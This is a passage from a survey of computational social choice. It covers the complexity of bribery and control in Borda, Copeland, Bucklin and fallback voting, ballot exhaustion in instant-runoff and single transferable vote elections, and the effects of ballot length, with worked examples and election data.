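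If the campaign may pay only to add p to ballots, there are algorithms for optimistic Borda and maximin that find a plan whose cost is within a factor O(log m) of the minimum. This restriction doesn't raise the minimum cost for maximin, because adding p is the best plan anyway, but for optimistic Borda it can exclude better plans, such as the use of fillers in the reduction above. Under the restriction, a rival who leads p by g points under Borda must be missing from at least g of the ballots to which p is added. Finding the cheapest collection of ballots that meets this requirement for every rival is a set-cover problem in which some elements need covering more than once, and the standard algorithm for that problem gives the logarithmic guarantee. If only a few rivals keep p from winning, dynamic programming can find the exact minimum in time exponential only in quantities that depend on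 those rivals.

Copeland⁰ is harder because p does not have to overtake every rival. If p is k points behind the leader, and adding p to lists cannot lower the leader's score, the campaign has to choose k new rivals for p to beat and the ballots to change. Baumeister and colleagues knew of no useful approximation algorithm for the corresponding covering problem. They classify extension bribery for Copeland⁰ as *W[1]-complete* when p is the only permitted addition and the parameters are k and the budget B. W[1]-completeness is the counterpart of NP-completeness for parameterized problems. It means that the problem is not fixed-parameter tractable unless two classes that most researchers believe to be different coincide. Even when p is only a few points behind and the budget covers only a few additions, the time needed to find the right ballots may therefore grow quickly with the size of the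 election.

The hardness comes from the *clique problem*, which asks whether a graph has q vertices all joined to one another. One reduction treats each vertex as a voter and each edge as a rival of p. Each voter leaves unranked only p and the edges that touch that voter's vertex, and p needs two more supporters to beat any rival. With a budget of q names, p can gain q(q − 1)/2 victories only if the q chosen vertices are all joined.

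The sketch in the paper is different and has a gap. It uses the vertices as both sets and elements. The set for a vertex contains that vertex and its neighbors, and the campaign needs q sets with q elements in common. In a graph with two groups of q vertices, where each vertex is joined to every vertex in the other group and to none in its own, the q sets from one group all contain the whole of the other. This meets the campaign's requirement, but for q ≥ 3 the graph has no clique of size q. Using edges as the elements fixes the problem, so the hardness result still holds.

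Voters in such constructions leave out very few rivals, unlike voters who submit typical short lists. Baumeister and colleagues left open whether the restricted Copeland⁰ problem becomes fixed-parameter tractable when each voter ranks only a few candidates.

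## Counts by elimination and exhausted ballots

A scoring rule has to specify how many points each unranked candidate gets. Rules that count by elimination don't, because at each stage a ballot counts only for its highest-ranked remaining candidate. The voter's omissions matter only once every candidate they ranked has been eliminated.

### Instant-runoff voting

*Instant-runoff voting* elects a single candidate as follows.

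1. Each ballot counts as one vote for the first name on it.
2. A candidate with more than half of the votes still in the count wins.
3. If nobody has that many, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, and each of that candidate's ballots moves to the next name on it that is still in the race.
4. A ballot with no such name leaves the count as an *exhausted ballot*. The count then returns to step 2.

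Suppose four voters list only a, three list b > c and two list c > b. No alternative has five of the nine votes, so c, which has the fewest, is eliminated. Both of c's ballots move to b, which beats a by 5 to 4. If the last two voters instead list only c, their ballots are exhausted when c is eliminated, and a wins by 4 to 3.

An exhausted ballot has the same effect as an abstention between the remaining candidates. This is appropriate for a voter who is indifferent between a and b. But if the two supporters of c preferred b, they caused the candidate they liked least to win by leaving b unranked. This can't happen with complete rankings, because every ballot ranks both finalists.

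### What "majority" means

In the second count, a has 4 of the 7 remaining ballots (57%) but only 4 of the 9 cast (44%). The "majority" in step 2 is a majority of the ballots still in the count. When all voters submit complete rankings, the two percentages are equal, although even then the winner has a majority only against the other finalist.

Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, collected 182 American elections in which no candidate had a majority of first choices. In 95 of them, the winner finished with less than half of all the ballots cast. This happened in 57 of the 72 elections where a cap kept voters from ranking every candidate, and in 38 of the 110 where they could. The cap probably explains only part of the difference, since it restricts voters mainly when there are many candidates. The lowest winning share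 was 24.3%, in a 2010 race for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors.

In New York City's 2021 Democratic primary for mayor, Eric Adams beat Kathryn Garcia in the last round by 404,513 votes to 397,316, with 140,202 ballots inactive, according to the official table reproduced in *Simpler Than You Think*. Adams had 50.4% of the remaining votes and 42.9% of the total including inactive ballots. Garcia would have won if all the inactive ballots had ranked one of the two finalists and about 52.6% of them had favored her.

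Whether this is a defect depends on why voters submit short lists. If the two supporters of c in the example really don't care whether a or b wins, no majority of the nine voters prefers either one, and no voting rule can produce such a majority. Graham-Squire and McCune accept this argument but still advise advocates of the method to stop promising majority winners.

Exhaustion does not necessarily change the winner. In Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House, Mary Peltola had 75,787 first choices, Sarah Palin 58,974 and Nick Begich 53,810. Begich was eliminated. Of his ballots, 27,070 moved to Palin, 15,478 moved to Peltola and 11,262 were exhausted, so Peltola won by 91,265 to 86,044. Palin would have needed about 73% of the exhausted ballots to win. Among Begich's supporters who named a second choice, 64% chose Palin. If the exhausted ballots had split the same way, Peltola would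 still have won by about 2,150 votes.

*Simpler Than You Think* uses several models to infer the missing preferences on exhausted ballots from voters who ranked more candidates. It finds that completing the ballots would probably change the outcome in only three of 110 recent American elections. If voters stop early because they dislike all the other candidates, however, they may differ from those who continue.

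### Several seats

The *single transferable vote* extends the method to elections with several winners. In the Scottish version, with n ballots and S seats, a candidate needs a *quota* of ⌊n/(S+1)⌋ + 1 votes, the smallest whole number that at most S candidates can reach. A candidate who reaches the quota wins a seat and keeps that many votes. To transfer the surplus, all of the winner's ballots pass to the next name, each at the same reduced weight. When nobody reaches the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes is eliminated, and that candidate's ballots pass to the next name at their current weight. The count ends when all seats are filled or the number of remaining candidates equals the number of unfilled seats.

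McCune and Naber (2026), in *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections*, recount the Alaska ballots as if there had been two seats. The quota is then 62,858, and Peltola is elected at once with a surplus of 12,929. Each of her ballots keeps a weight of 0.17, and the transfers give Begich 8,059 votes and Palin 790. Begich then leads Palin by 61,869 to 59,764 and wins the second seat. The 23,733 ballots that rank only Peltola are exhausted. They are 12.6% of all ballots, but only 2.2% of the total voting weight is lost, because most of their weight has already gone into electing Peltola.

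The same distinction matters in real multi-seat elections. McCune and Naber followed every ballot, about 5.5 million in all, through 1,070 Scottish local elections, and repeated the analysis for 477 local elections in New South Wales, Australia.

| Share of the total | Scotland | New South Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausted ballots | 27.9% | 20.9% |
| Exhausted ballots whose first choice lost | 5.4% | 3.9% |
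| Exhausted ballots with no winner among the top S names | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| Voting weight lost | 7.1% | 6.6% |

The researchers stop each count once further transfers can't affect the result, so all these figures are lower than a full count would give. The definition of representation in the third row is also generous. A voter whose second choice won counts as represented even if that candidate was elected before the ballot could help, so lost weight is the better measure of lost influence.

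McCune and Naber also completed the Scottish ballots in three ways. Adding the strongest loser to every ballot that lacked that candidate changed the result in 745 elections, and adding the two strongest losers changed it in at most 754, but no real electorate would behave like this. Extending each ballot in proportion to the longer ballots that began with the same names changed one seat in each of 130 elections, or 3.5% of all seats. In 35 of the 50 elections with the highest exhaustion rates, two Scottish National Party candidates were competing for the last seat, and many voters may well have had no preference between them.

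Truncation also lets candidates win without reaching the quota. In 127 of the 3,718 Scottish contests for a seat, the winner would have fallen short of the quota even after every loser had been eliminated. In the ward of Stranraer and the Rhins in 2017, the quota was 1,055, and the last two winners had 1,013 and 912 votes, with no losers left whose votes could be transferred. If every voter ranked all the candidates, no part of a vote would leave the count early, and every winner would reach the quota by the end.

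Some ballots lose their influence for a reason unrelated to truncation, and ranking more candidates would not restore it. In a 2022 election in Rutherglen, the Labour candidate Martin Lennon reached the quota of 1,270 votes exactly and so had no surplus. The 988 ballots that ranked Lennon first and his party colleague Jack McGinty second therefore transferred to McGinty with zero weight, and he was eliminated by about 13 votes.

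### How ballot length changes the winner

A cap on ballot length shortens many voters' lists at once. Tomlinson, Ugander and Kleinberg (2022), in *Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting*, ask how many different candidates can win as the cap varies while the voters' preferences stay the same. They assume that each voter has a fixed, possibly incomplete list and submits as much of it as the cap allows.

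With k candidates, changing the number of names a ballot has room for can produce up to k − 1 different winners. The nine-voter example above reaches this maximum for k = 3, since a wins by 4 to 3 if the ballot has room for one name and b wins by 5 to 4 if it has room for two. The smallest number of voters that makes the maximum possible without the result depending on a tie is nine for k = 3 and 2k² − 2k for k > 3.

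With four candidates, 24 voters are enough to produce three different winners. In a simplified version of the researchers' construction, four voters list only a, three list a > d > c, six list only b, six list only c, three list d > b and two list d > c.

| Names allowed | First count | After d drops out | After a drops out | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a 7, b 6, c 6, d 5 | a 7, b 6, c 6 | (a stays in) | a |
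| 2 | a 7, b 6, c 6, d 5 | b 9, c 8, a 7 | b 9, c 8 | b |
| 3 | a 7, b 6, c 6, d 5 | b 9, c 8, a 7 | c 11, b 9 | c |

Each additional candidate that voters may rank allows one more round of transfers, and each round puts a new candidate in the lead. If voters may rank fewer candidates, the ballots become exhausted just before they would have changed the order.

When each ballot is capped at h names, the winner can't be any of the first h candidates who would drop out without a cap. Before the h-th elimination, only h − 1 candidates have dropped out, so no ballot has needed more than its first h names. The cap has not yet made a difference, and the first h candidates drop out in the same order as they would without it. Tomlinson and colleagues prove that this is the only restriction on which sequences of winners are possible as h varies. With enough candidates, for example, one of them could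 win at every odd h and another at every even h.

Voluntary truncation probably doesn't cause the instability, even though these constructions use lists that end at carefully chosen places. The researchers used a computer search to find electorates of voters with complete rankings that produce k − 1 winners for each k from 4 to 10. Whether such electorates exist for every k is an open question.

The maximum number of winners is somewhat lower when preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that the candidates can be placed in a line so that each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favorite in either direction. With five or more candidates, k − 1 winners are impossible. That many winners would require the candidate with the most first choices to drop out second, so at least three others would have to overtake that candidate after the first elimination. But only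 the eliminated candidate's two neighbors on the line can gain ballots, so at most two can overtake. The maximum still grows at least as fast as the square root of k.

To see how often this happens in practice, Tomlinson and colleagues took 168 elections from PrefLib, a public library of preference data, and recounted them with the ballots cut to each shorter length. Across the different lengths, 41 elections had two different winners and one had three, so a shorter ballot could have changed the outcome in a quarter of the elections. The proportion was about 14% where the original ballot had room for at most five names and 35% where it had room for more.

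The figure of one quarter includes ballots cut to a single name, which turn the election into a plurality vote, so part of it reflects the familiar difference between plurality and instant-runoff voting. In the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, for example, Kurt Wright had the most first choices but Bob Kiss won the instant-runoff count. More than half of the elections in the data, 87 in all, come from anonymous organizations, some with very few voters, and may not resemble public elections. On the other hand, some of the original ballots were already capped, as in San Francisco, where voters could rank only three candidates, so the data can't show who would have won if voters could have ranked more. The researchers acknowledge that voters might also choose different names if they had fewer places.

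### How much voters have to reveal

Counting is fast however many candidates each ballot ranks. With m candidates there are at most m − 1 rounds, and each ballot only moves down its own list, so counting n ballots takes roughly n·m steps. But if there are ties, deciding whether some way of breaking them would elect a given candidate is NP-complete, even with complete rankings.

Getting enough information from the voters is the harder problem. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (2024) considers procedures that can ask voters only about sets of fewer than all m candidates. It constructs m electorates that answer all such questions identically but elect m different candidates, so no such procedure can guarantee the right winner with a probability above 1/m, no better than a random guess. A truncated ballot gives different information, because a voter has to consider the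 whole field to name a favorite, but it doesn't guarantee the right winner either. In the computer-generated examples with complete rankings, cutting the last two names from every ranking is enough to change the result.

The alternative is to ask voters for another choice only when it is needed to continue the count. In a protocol that Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm described in 2005, every voter first names a favorite. After each elimination, only the supporters of the eliminated candidate name their next choice among those who remain. The protocol always elects the candidate who would win with complete rankings.

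It also needs few answers. When j candidates remain, the weakest has at most n/j supporters, because the lowest score can't exceed the average, so the total number of answers is at most n(1 + 1/m + 1/(m−1) + … + 1/3). With 20 candidates, this is at most about 3.1 names per voter on average, compared with 19 for a complete ranking. A voter whose choices keep being eliminated has to answer many more times.

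The sum in brackets grows like log m, and naming one of m candidates takes about log m bits, so the voters send on the order of n(log m)² bits. *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (de Panafieu, Durand and Lang, 2026) proves that no protocol can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case, which settles a question open since 2005.

| Rule | Bits that n voters must send, up to a constant factor |
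|---|---|
| Plurality | n log m |
| Instant-runoff, single-peaked preferences | n log m |
| Instant-runoff, any preferences | n(log m)² |
| Borda | n·m log m |

The proof uses a *fooling set*, a collection of electorates that all have the same winner. For any two of them, taking each voter's ranking from one or the other can produce a mixture with a different winner. If a protocol received the same messages from both electorates, it would also receive them from every mixture, so it would name the wrong winner in at least one case. Each electorate in the collection therefore needs its own sequence of messages, and the number of bits must be at least the logarithm of the collection's size.

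A small example has six voters and three candidates, with ties broken in favor of the earlier letter. Two voters rank a > c > b, two rank b > c > a, one ranks c > a > b and one ranks c > b > a. All three candidates start with two votes, so c drops out. This leaves a and b tied at three votes, and a wins. The result is the same for every arrangement of these rankings among the voters. Two such arrangements may give the same voter different rankings, such as b > c > a in the first and c > a > b in the second. If that voter's ranking in the first arrangement is replaced with the one from the second, b has only one vote and drops out, and c wins with four of the six votes. The researchers generalize this example and count the arrangements.

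Single-peaked preferences reduce the communication needed because, once everyone has named a favorite, a voter only has to say whether the next choice is to the left or the right of the eliminated candidate, which takes one bit. The single transferable vote needs the same order of communication as instant-runoff voting when the number of seats is fixed.

An interactive count requires voters to stay online or come back when asked. De Panafieu and colleagues consider this unrealistic for large political elections but reasonable for small or low-stakes ones. Voters must also be able and willing to answer. A voter with no opinion on the remaining candidates will still end up with an exhausted ballot, just as on paper.

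### When a defective ballot becomes a short one

Voters who rank many candidates can still end up with short lists if they make a mistake. Alaska's ballot is a grid with a row for each candidate and a column for each ranking, which allows three kinds of error:

- A *skipped ranking* is an empty column with a mark in some later column. The count passes over one skipped ranking, but two in a row make the ballot inactive.
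- An *overvote* is a column with marks for two or more candidates.
- A *duplicate ranking* is a mark for the same candidate in more than one column. Officials count the highest and "disregard the remaining rankings for that candidate."

Horowitz (2026), in *Counting by the Book*, wrote an interpretation of these rules in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved that a counting program follows it. The state's own software is proprietary, so Horowitz also tested combinations of rules against the state's 22 published round-by-round reports. Exactly one of the combinations tested matched all 22. This is strong evidence of how the software treats these ballots, but it is still an inference from the output.

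The two sets of rules differ on a ballot from November 2022 that ranks Begich first, second and third and Palin fourth. Under Horowitz's interpretation, the vote passes to Palin once Begich is eliminated. Under the rules that match the published results, the repeated marks for Begich are disregarded, which leaves the second and third columns blank. Because these count as two skipped rankings in a row, the ballot becomes inactive, as if the voter had listed only Begich.

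On another ballot, Begich is first, the Libertarian Chris Bye and a write-in share second place, and Palin is third. Both second-place candidates had been eliminated by the time Begich was. The statute makes a ballot inactive when an overvote occurs "at the highest ranking for a continuing candidate", so Horowitz's program ignores this overvote and counts the ballot for Palin. The rules that match the published results end the ranking at the first overvote, whether or not the candidates in it are still in the race.

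Across 115 contests since 2022, the two sets of rules treat 75 ballot records differently, 72 because of duplicate rankings and three because of overvotes. These records come from 10 contests. Both sets of rules produce the same winner in every contest, and no final margin changes by more than seven votes. One state House race in 2022 had a published margin of seven votes, but it had no ballots of this kind.

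Horowitz's case is strongest for overvotes, since cutting the list at every overvote makes the statute's reference to a continuing candidate pointless. For duplicates, "disregard" could mean that the extra marks earn no vote or that they are treated as if they were never made. The rules that match the published results treat a duplicate mark as blank in the test for skipped rankings but as a mark in the test for overvotes. This combination excludes every vote that either consistent reading would exclude, and each of those readings counts some votes that the combination excludes. Alaska's courts generally prefer to preserve votes when the voter's choice is clear, which also weighs against the combination.

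Unlike ordinary short lists, these ballots show the preference that the count treats as missing. The voter who marked Begich three times and then Palin preferred Palin to Peltola. In close races, errors in handling such ballots can decide the outcome. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, officials declared Nick Resnick the winner instead of Mike Hutchinson because the software was configured incorrectly for one class of mismarked ballots.

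## Ranked lists of approved candidates: Bucklin and fallback voting

*Bucklin voting* counts each ballot for its top candidate, then for its top two, then for its top three, until more than half of the voters support the same candidate, whereas an elimination rule counts a ballot for only one candidate at a time. Grand Junction, Colorado, used Bucklin voting from 1909 to 1922 (Erdélyi, Fellows and colleagues, 2012, *Control Complexity in Bucklin and Fallback Voting*). If voters may submit short lists, Bucklin voting needs another provision, because the names can run out before any candidate has a majority.

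### Counting by levels

A candidate's *level i score* is the number of voters who rank that candidate among their top i. With n voters, a strict majority is ⌊n/2⌋ + 1. The count starts at level 1 and proceeds one level at a time until at least one candidate's score reaches a strict majority. That candidate wins, or the one with the highest score if several reach a majority at the same level.

When every ballot ranks all m candidates, the count ends by level ⌊m/2⌋ + 1. The n voters give a total of n·i votes through level i, an average of n·i/m per candidate. Once i exceeds m/2, this average exceeds n/2, so at least one candidate has a majority.

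In *Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference*, Brams and Sanver (2006) propose *fallback voting*, in which voters rank only the candidates they approve of. Votes are counted as in Bucklin voting, except that a ballot adds no more support once its list ends. If no candidate has a majority at any level, the one with the most approvals wins. The rule therefore treats an unranked candidate as rejected. Brams and Sanver write that Bucklin made the same assumption about voters who did not rank everyone. According to Erdélyi and colleagues, the "Bucklin voting" that many other American cities adopted between 1910 and 1917 was actually fallback voting.

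Suppose four of nine voters prefer a > b > c, three prefer b > c > a and two prefer c > b > a. Five votes are a strict majority. The table shows three sets of ballots that are consistent with these preferences.

| Ballots of the four, the three and the two | Level 1 | Level 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| a > b > c; b > c > a; c > b > a | a 4, b 3, c 2 | a 4, b 9, c 5 | b |
| a; b > c; c | a 4, b 3, c 2 | a 4, b 3, c 5 | c |
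| a; b; c | a 4, b 3, c 2 | a 4, b 3, c 2 | a |

With complete rankings, b and c both have a majority on level 2, and b wins with the higher score. If the supporters of a and c list only their favorites, b loses six votes on level 2 and c wins. If everyone casts a bullet vote, no candidate gets a majority, and a wins with four approvals, although five of the nine voters like a least.

Truncation can't change the winner if every voter lists at least ⌊m/2⌋ + 1 of the m candidates, because the scores are then the same as for complete rankings down to the level where the count must end. With eleven candidates, each voter would have to list six, but New York City's ballot has room for only five.

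Under both rules, a candidate at the top of more than half of the ballots wins on level 1. But Erdélyi, Piras and Rothe (2010) state in *Bucklin Voting is Broadly Resistant to Control* that fallback voting can fail to elect a majority's favorite. This can happen only if some voters leave their favorite off the ballot. For example, if two of three voters like candidate *a* best but approve of nobody, and the third lists candidate *b*, *b* wins with one approval.

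### Preference approval voting

Brams and Sanver also propose *preference approval voting*, in which each voter ranks all the candidates and marks where in the ranking their approval stops. If a majority approves of at most one candidate, the candidate with the most approvals wins. If a majority approves of two or more, the winner is the one who beats each of the others in this group head to head. If a cycle leaves no such candidate, the most approved candidate in the cycle wins.

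Fallback voting, preference approval voting and approval voting can elect three different candidates from the same preferences. In an example with nine voters, four approve of a > b > c, three approve of b > c, and two approve of d > a > c. Fallback voting elects b, who leads a by 7 to 6 on level 2. Approval voting elects c, whom all nine voters approve of. Preference approval voting elects a, who beats both b and c head to head by 6 to 3.

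The complete ranking matters when some voters approve none of the leading candidates. Suppose two of seven voters list a > b, two list b > a and three list only c. Under fallback voting, a and b tie on level 2 with four votes each. Under preference approval voting, c's three supporters would also rank a and b, and their preference would decide the election.

Kamwa, in *On Two Voting systems that combine approval and preferences*, finds that the two rules satisfy and fail the same criteria. Unlike approval voting, both are Pareto optimal, meaning they don't elect a candidate if every voter prefers the same other candidate. Under fallback voting, however, such a candidate can still tie for first. If two of five voters list x > y and the other three each list a different candidate, x and y tie with two approvals, even if all five prefer x to y.

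### Changing who takes part

Much of the research on these rules concerns *electoral control*, in which the person running the election, called the chair, tries to change the result by changing who takes part. The chair can do this in several ways:

- The chair adds candidates from a pool of possible spoilers, with or without a limit on the number, or adds voters up to a limit.
- The chair deletes candidates or voters up to a limit.
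- The chair splits the voters into two groups. Each group holds a first round with all the candidates, and the winners meet in a final in which everyone votes. This resembles gerrymandering with two districts.
- The chair splits the candidates into two groups. The winners of a first round in one group meet either the whole other group or the winners of a first round in that group.

In the split elections, either all candidates who tie in a first round advance ("ties promote") or none of them do ("ties eliminate"). Control is *constructive* if the chair wants a certain candidate to be the only winner, and *destructive* if the chair wants to prevent this. The combinations give 22 standard types of control. The model assumes that the chair knows every ballot.

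Every Bucklin election is a fallback election in which all voters approve of all candidates. The chair doesn't alter any ballots, so an algorithm that solves a control problem for every fallback election also solves it for Bucklin elections. Therefore, if the problem is NP-hard for Bucklin voting, it is also NP-hard for fallback voting. The converse doesn't follow, because the hard fallback elections may require voters who approve of only some candidates.

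| Type of control | Bucklin, constructive | Bucklin, destructive | Fallback, constructive | Fallback, destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding candidates, with or without a limit | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Deleting candidates | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Splitting candidates, all four versions | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Adding voters | NP-hard | polynomial | NP-hard | polynomial |
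| Deleting voters | NP-hard | polynomial | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Splitting voters, ties eliminate | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Splitting voters, ties promote | NP-hard | open in 2012 | NP-hard | NP-hard |

These results are from Erdélyi and colleagues. The two rules differ in a single entry, where hardness has been proved for fallback voting but remains open for Bucklin voting. So nearly all the hardness already arises when voters rank every candidate.

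The hardness comes from the ranking. Approval voting, which uses no ranking, is NP-hard to control in only four of the 22 types. In nine others the chair can never succeed, and the remaining nine are easy. Deleting a candidate under approval voting leaves everyone else's score unchanged, but under Bucklin voting it moves the candidates ranked below the deleted one up a level. Suppose three voters rank a > c > b > d, two rank b > d > c > a and one ranks d > a > c > b. Candidate a wins on level 2 with four of the six votes. If the chair deletes b, c moves up to second place on two ballots and beats a by 5 to 4 on level 2.

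Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues (2026), in *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems*, ask which types of control are the same problem. They start from 44 types, because they also distinguish between winning alone and winning in a tie. They prove that a constructive type never coincides with a destructive one, whatever the voting rule. For example, in a one-candidate election that the chair can't change, exactly one of the two goals is already met. For seven rules, including Bucklin and fallback voting, they find 64 new pairs of types that coincide and 1,901 that don't. Any Bucklin election that separates two types also separates them under fallback voting.

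### Why deleting voters is hard

The proof for constructive control by deleting voters uses the *dominating set problem*. Given a graph with n vertices, it asks whether one can choose k of them so that every other vertex is joined to at least one of the chosen ones. Erdélyi and colleagues turn each vertex into a candidate, and add a candidate w, whom the chair supports, and a rival c. The chair may delete up to k voters. There are 2n + k − 1 voters in three groups:

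1. For each vertex, one voter ranks that vertex and its neighbors at the top, followed by c. This voter ranks w near the bottom.
2. For each vertex, another voter ranks all the vertices outside that neighborhood at the top and w in position n + 1.
3. The other k − 1 voters rank c first and w last.

Filler candidates take the remaining high positions without getting many votes. Every vertex has exactly n votes down to level n + 1, because each neighborhood has two ballots and every vertex is near the top of one of them. Candidate w also has n votes, and c has n + k − 1.

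If the chair deletes k voters from the first group, a majority of the remaining 2n − 1 voters is n, and c is left with n − 1 votes. Candidate w then wins alone on level n + 1 if every vertex candidate has lost at least one vote, which happens exactly when the k deleted voters correspond to a dominating set. Deleting fewer than k voters would leave the majority threshold above n, and deleting voters from the second group would take votes away from w.

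The reduction also shows that the problem is *W[2]-hard* when the parameter is the number of deleted voters. W[2] contains W[1], so the problem is also unlikely to be fixed-parameter tractable. The researchers prove similar results for adding voters and for adding or deleting candidates. Destructive control by adding or deleting voters is easy because the chair only needs one rival to do well enough. The algorithm for adding voters checks the rivals one at a time in each of at most m + 1 stages.

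The construction includes fillers because every voter in it ranks every candidate. In a proof for fallback voting, voters can leave out irrelevant candidates, but as *Bucklin Voting is Broadly Resistant to Control* points out, a proof for Bucklin voting has to place each of them somewhere in the ranking, where they may collect votes.

### The case that needs short lists

The rules differ in the entry for destructive control by splitting the voters when ties promote. The proof for that entry starts from the *hitting set problem*, which is to decide whether one can choose at most k elements so that every set in a given collection contains at least one of them.

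The candidates are the elements, a rival w, and c, whom the chair wants to stop. For each set, k + 1 voters list w, then the members of the set, then c. If no member of the set reaches the final, c moves up to second place on these ballots and gains k + 1 votes on level 2. For each element, one voter lists c, then that element, then w, so w loses one level-2 vote for every element that reaches the final. Further ballots adjust the totals so that w can catch up with c only if at most k elements reach the final and every set contains at least one of them.

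The chair therefore has to get the right elements into the final, although few voters support them. Suppose k = 2 and the elements are x and y. The chair can put four voters in one group, with the lists c > x > w, c > y > w, x alone, and y alone. Each of c, w, x and y has two approvals. None has the three votes needed for a majority, so the approval count decides, and all four advance in a tie.

With complete rankings, some candidate in this group would reach three votes at some level, and only candidates tied with that candidate at that level could also advance. Under fallback voting, candidates with little support can still advance together because nobody needs a majority. Several candidates can also tie with a majority, so the open entry for Bucklin doesn't mean that the problem is easy.

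### Manipulation and bribery

Results for one rule don't carry over to the other as easily when voters change their ballots, because fallback voting also lets them submit shorter lists. *Complexity of Manipulation, Bribery, and Campaign Management in Bucklin and Fallback Voting* (Faliszewski, Reisch and colleagues, 2013) therefore proves results for each rule separately.

| Problem | Bucklin | Fallback |
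|---|---|---|
| Manipulation by a coalition, equal weights | polynomial | polynomial |
| Manipulation by a coalition, different weights, constructive | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Manipulation by a coalition, different weights, destructive | polynomial | polynomial |
| Bribery, constructive | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Bribery, destructive, with weights or prices but not both | polynomial | polynomial |
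| Bribery, destructive, with weights and prices | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Bucklin and fallback voting differ when a coalition of voters with different weights tries to elect a candidate p. Under fallback voting, the coalition's best strategy is for every member to list only p. This gives p their full support and the other candidates none, so if it fails, no other ballots from the coalition would elect p.

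Under Bucklin voting, the coalition's members have to rank someone second. The hardness proof uses the *partition problem*, which asks whether one can divide a list of whole numbers into two parts with equal sums. The numbers become the members' weights and add up to 2K. The other voters have a total weight of 6K − 2, so a majority is 4K, which p can reach on level 2 at the earliest. On that level the three rivals already have 3K − 1, 3K − 1 and 4K − 2 votes. Each member has a weight of at least 2, so a second place from any of them would give the strongest rival a majority. The other two rivals can each receive at most K without reaching one. The coalition must therefore divide its second places between them into two parts of weight K, which solves the partition problem. Under fallback voting the members can leave second place blank, so they don't have to make this division.

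In constructive bribery, a briber tries to make a candidate p win by rewriting a limited number of ballots. A reduction from exact cover shows that this problem is computationally hard even when voters list few candidates. Given 3m elements and n sets, the proof for fallback voting uses 4n voters and treats each element as a candidate. Each element has n approvals and p has n − m, so no candidate is near a majority and the approval count decides the winner. The briber can rewrite m ballots, which raises p to at most n approvals. For p to win alone, each of the 3m elements must therefore lose an approval. For each set, one voter lists its three members, and the briber can succeed only by choosing m of these voters whose sets cover every element exactly once.

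Destructive bribery is easier because the briber needs only one rival to match the targeted candidate. The algorithm tries each rival at each level and sorts the useful ballots into five types by where they place the two candidates. It then tries every way of dividing the permitted number of changes among the types, and within each type it picks the heaviest ballots if voters have weights or the cheapest if they have prices. If voters have both, it is no longer clear which ballots to pick, and the problem is NP-complete even with two candidates.

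### Running a campaign

Faliszewski and colleagues also study campaigns that change ballots only slightly. In *swap bribery*, the campaign pays a voter to swap two neighboring names, and each swap has its own price. This problem is NP-complete for both rules, even with two voters. Schlotter, Faliszewski and Elkind had shown in 2011 that it can be solved in polynomial time for both rules if every swap must move the campaign's own candidate up.

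Two further problems concern names that are missing from fallback ballots, and they differ in what the voter thinks of the unranked candidates.

In *support bribery*, each voter has a complete ranking in mind but approves only of the candidates above a certain point. The campaign pays to move that point up or down. If a voter ranks p fifth and approves of only the top two candidates, gaining that voter's approval for p also gains approvals for the candidates ranked third and fourth. Schlotter and her coauthors proved that support bribery is NP-complete for fallback voting.

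In extension bribery, by contrast, the voter has no order among the unranked candidates, so the campaign can add p directly. As under pessimistic scoring, the campaign has no reason to add anyone else. Faliszewski and colleagues show that the problem can be solved in polynomial time when all voters have equal weight. For each level s, the algorithm considers the ballots that omit p and list at most s − 1 candidates, since p would count by level s if added to them. It adds p to the cheapest of these ballots first and checks whether p can win within the budget.

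When voters have different weights, extension bribery is NP-complete, because the campaign again has to solve a partition problem. When the weights are equal, the problem is easy if voters are indifferent among the candidates they left off the list, but hard if they have a ranking of them in mind, even though the ballots look the same.

### How often the chair succeeds

These hardness results all concern the worst case. Erdélyi and colleagues call such results "at best an indication of security" against control.

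In *Control Complexity in Bucklin, Fallback, and Plurality Voting*, Rothe and Schend (2018) tested how hard the problems are in practice by searching for successful control in randomly generated elections. The numbers of candidates and voters varied independently, each taking the values 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, which gives 36 election sizes. They generated 500 elections of each size for every combination of 18 types of control, two rules and two models of voter behavior, or 1,296,000 elections in total. In the first model, every ranking is equally likely. In the second, about a third of the voters share one ballot, another third share a second ballot, and the rest vote at random. For fallback voting, they cut each ranking at a random length.

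The program tested the most promising changes first and stopped after ten minutes. The table gives some results for the model in which every ranking is equally likely. The ranges show the lowest and highest success rates among the 36 sizes, and timeouts are given as shares of the 18,000 elections in each case.

| Type of control | Fallback, success | Fallback, timeouts | Bucklin, success | Bucklin, timeouts |
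|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding candidates, constructive | 1–11% | 51% | 0–23% | 50% |
| Adding candidates, destructive | 53–92% | 11% | 71–99% | 6% |
| Deleting candidates, destructive | 8–78% | 15% | 48–99% | 7% |
| Deleting voters, constructive | 2–97% | 16% | 2–100% | 11% |
| Splitting voters, ties promote, constructive | 1–53% | 40% | 1–72% | 31% |
| Splitting voters, ties promote, destructive | 37–100% | 6% | 60–100% | 3% |

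Rothe and Schend conclude that a chair can often solve NP-hard control problems in practice. The evidence is strongest for destructive control. In the last row, where the theoretical results for the two rules differ, the program reached an answer in 94% of the fallback elections and 97% of the Bucklin elections. Rothe and Schend suggest that random ballots are unlikely to reproduce the complicated structure of the elections in the hardness proofs.

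The evidence is much weaker for constructive control by adding candidates. With up to 16 candidates, the program usually established that the chair couldn't succeed. With 128 candidates and 128 voters, it timed out in 499 of 500 fallback elections. A timeout shows only that this program failed to reach an answer in the time allowed, and a better program might solve more of these cases.

The fallback elections had lower success rates than the Bucklin elections in most of these rows. Short lists may make control possible in fewer elections, but the fallback runs also timed out more often, so some of the difference may come from successes that the program did not find in time.

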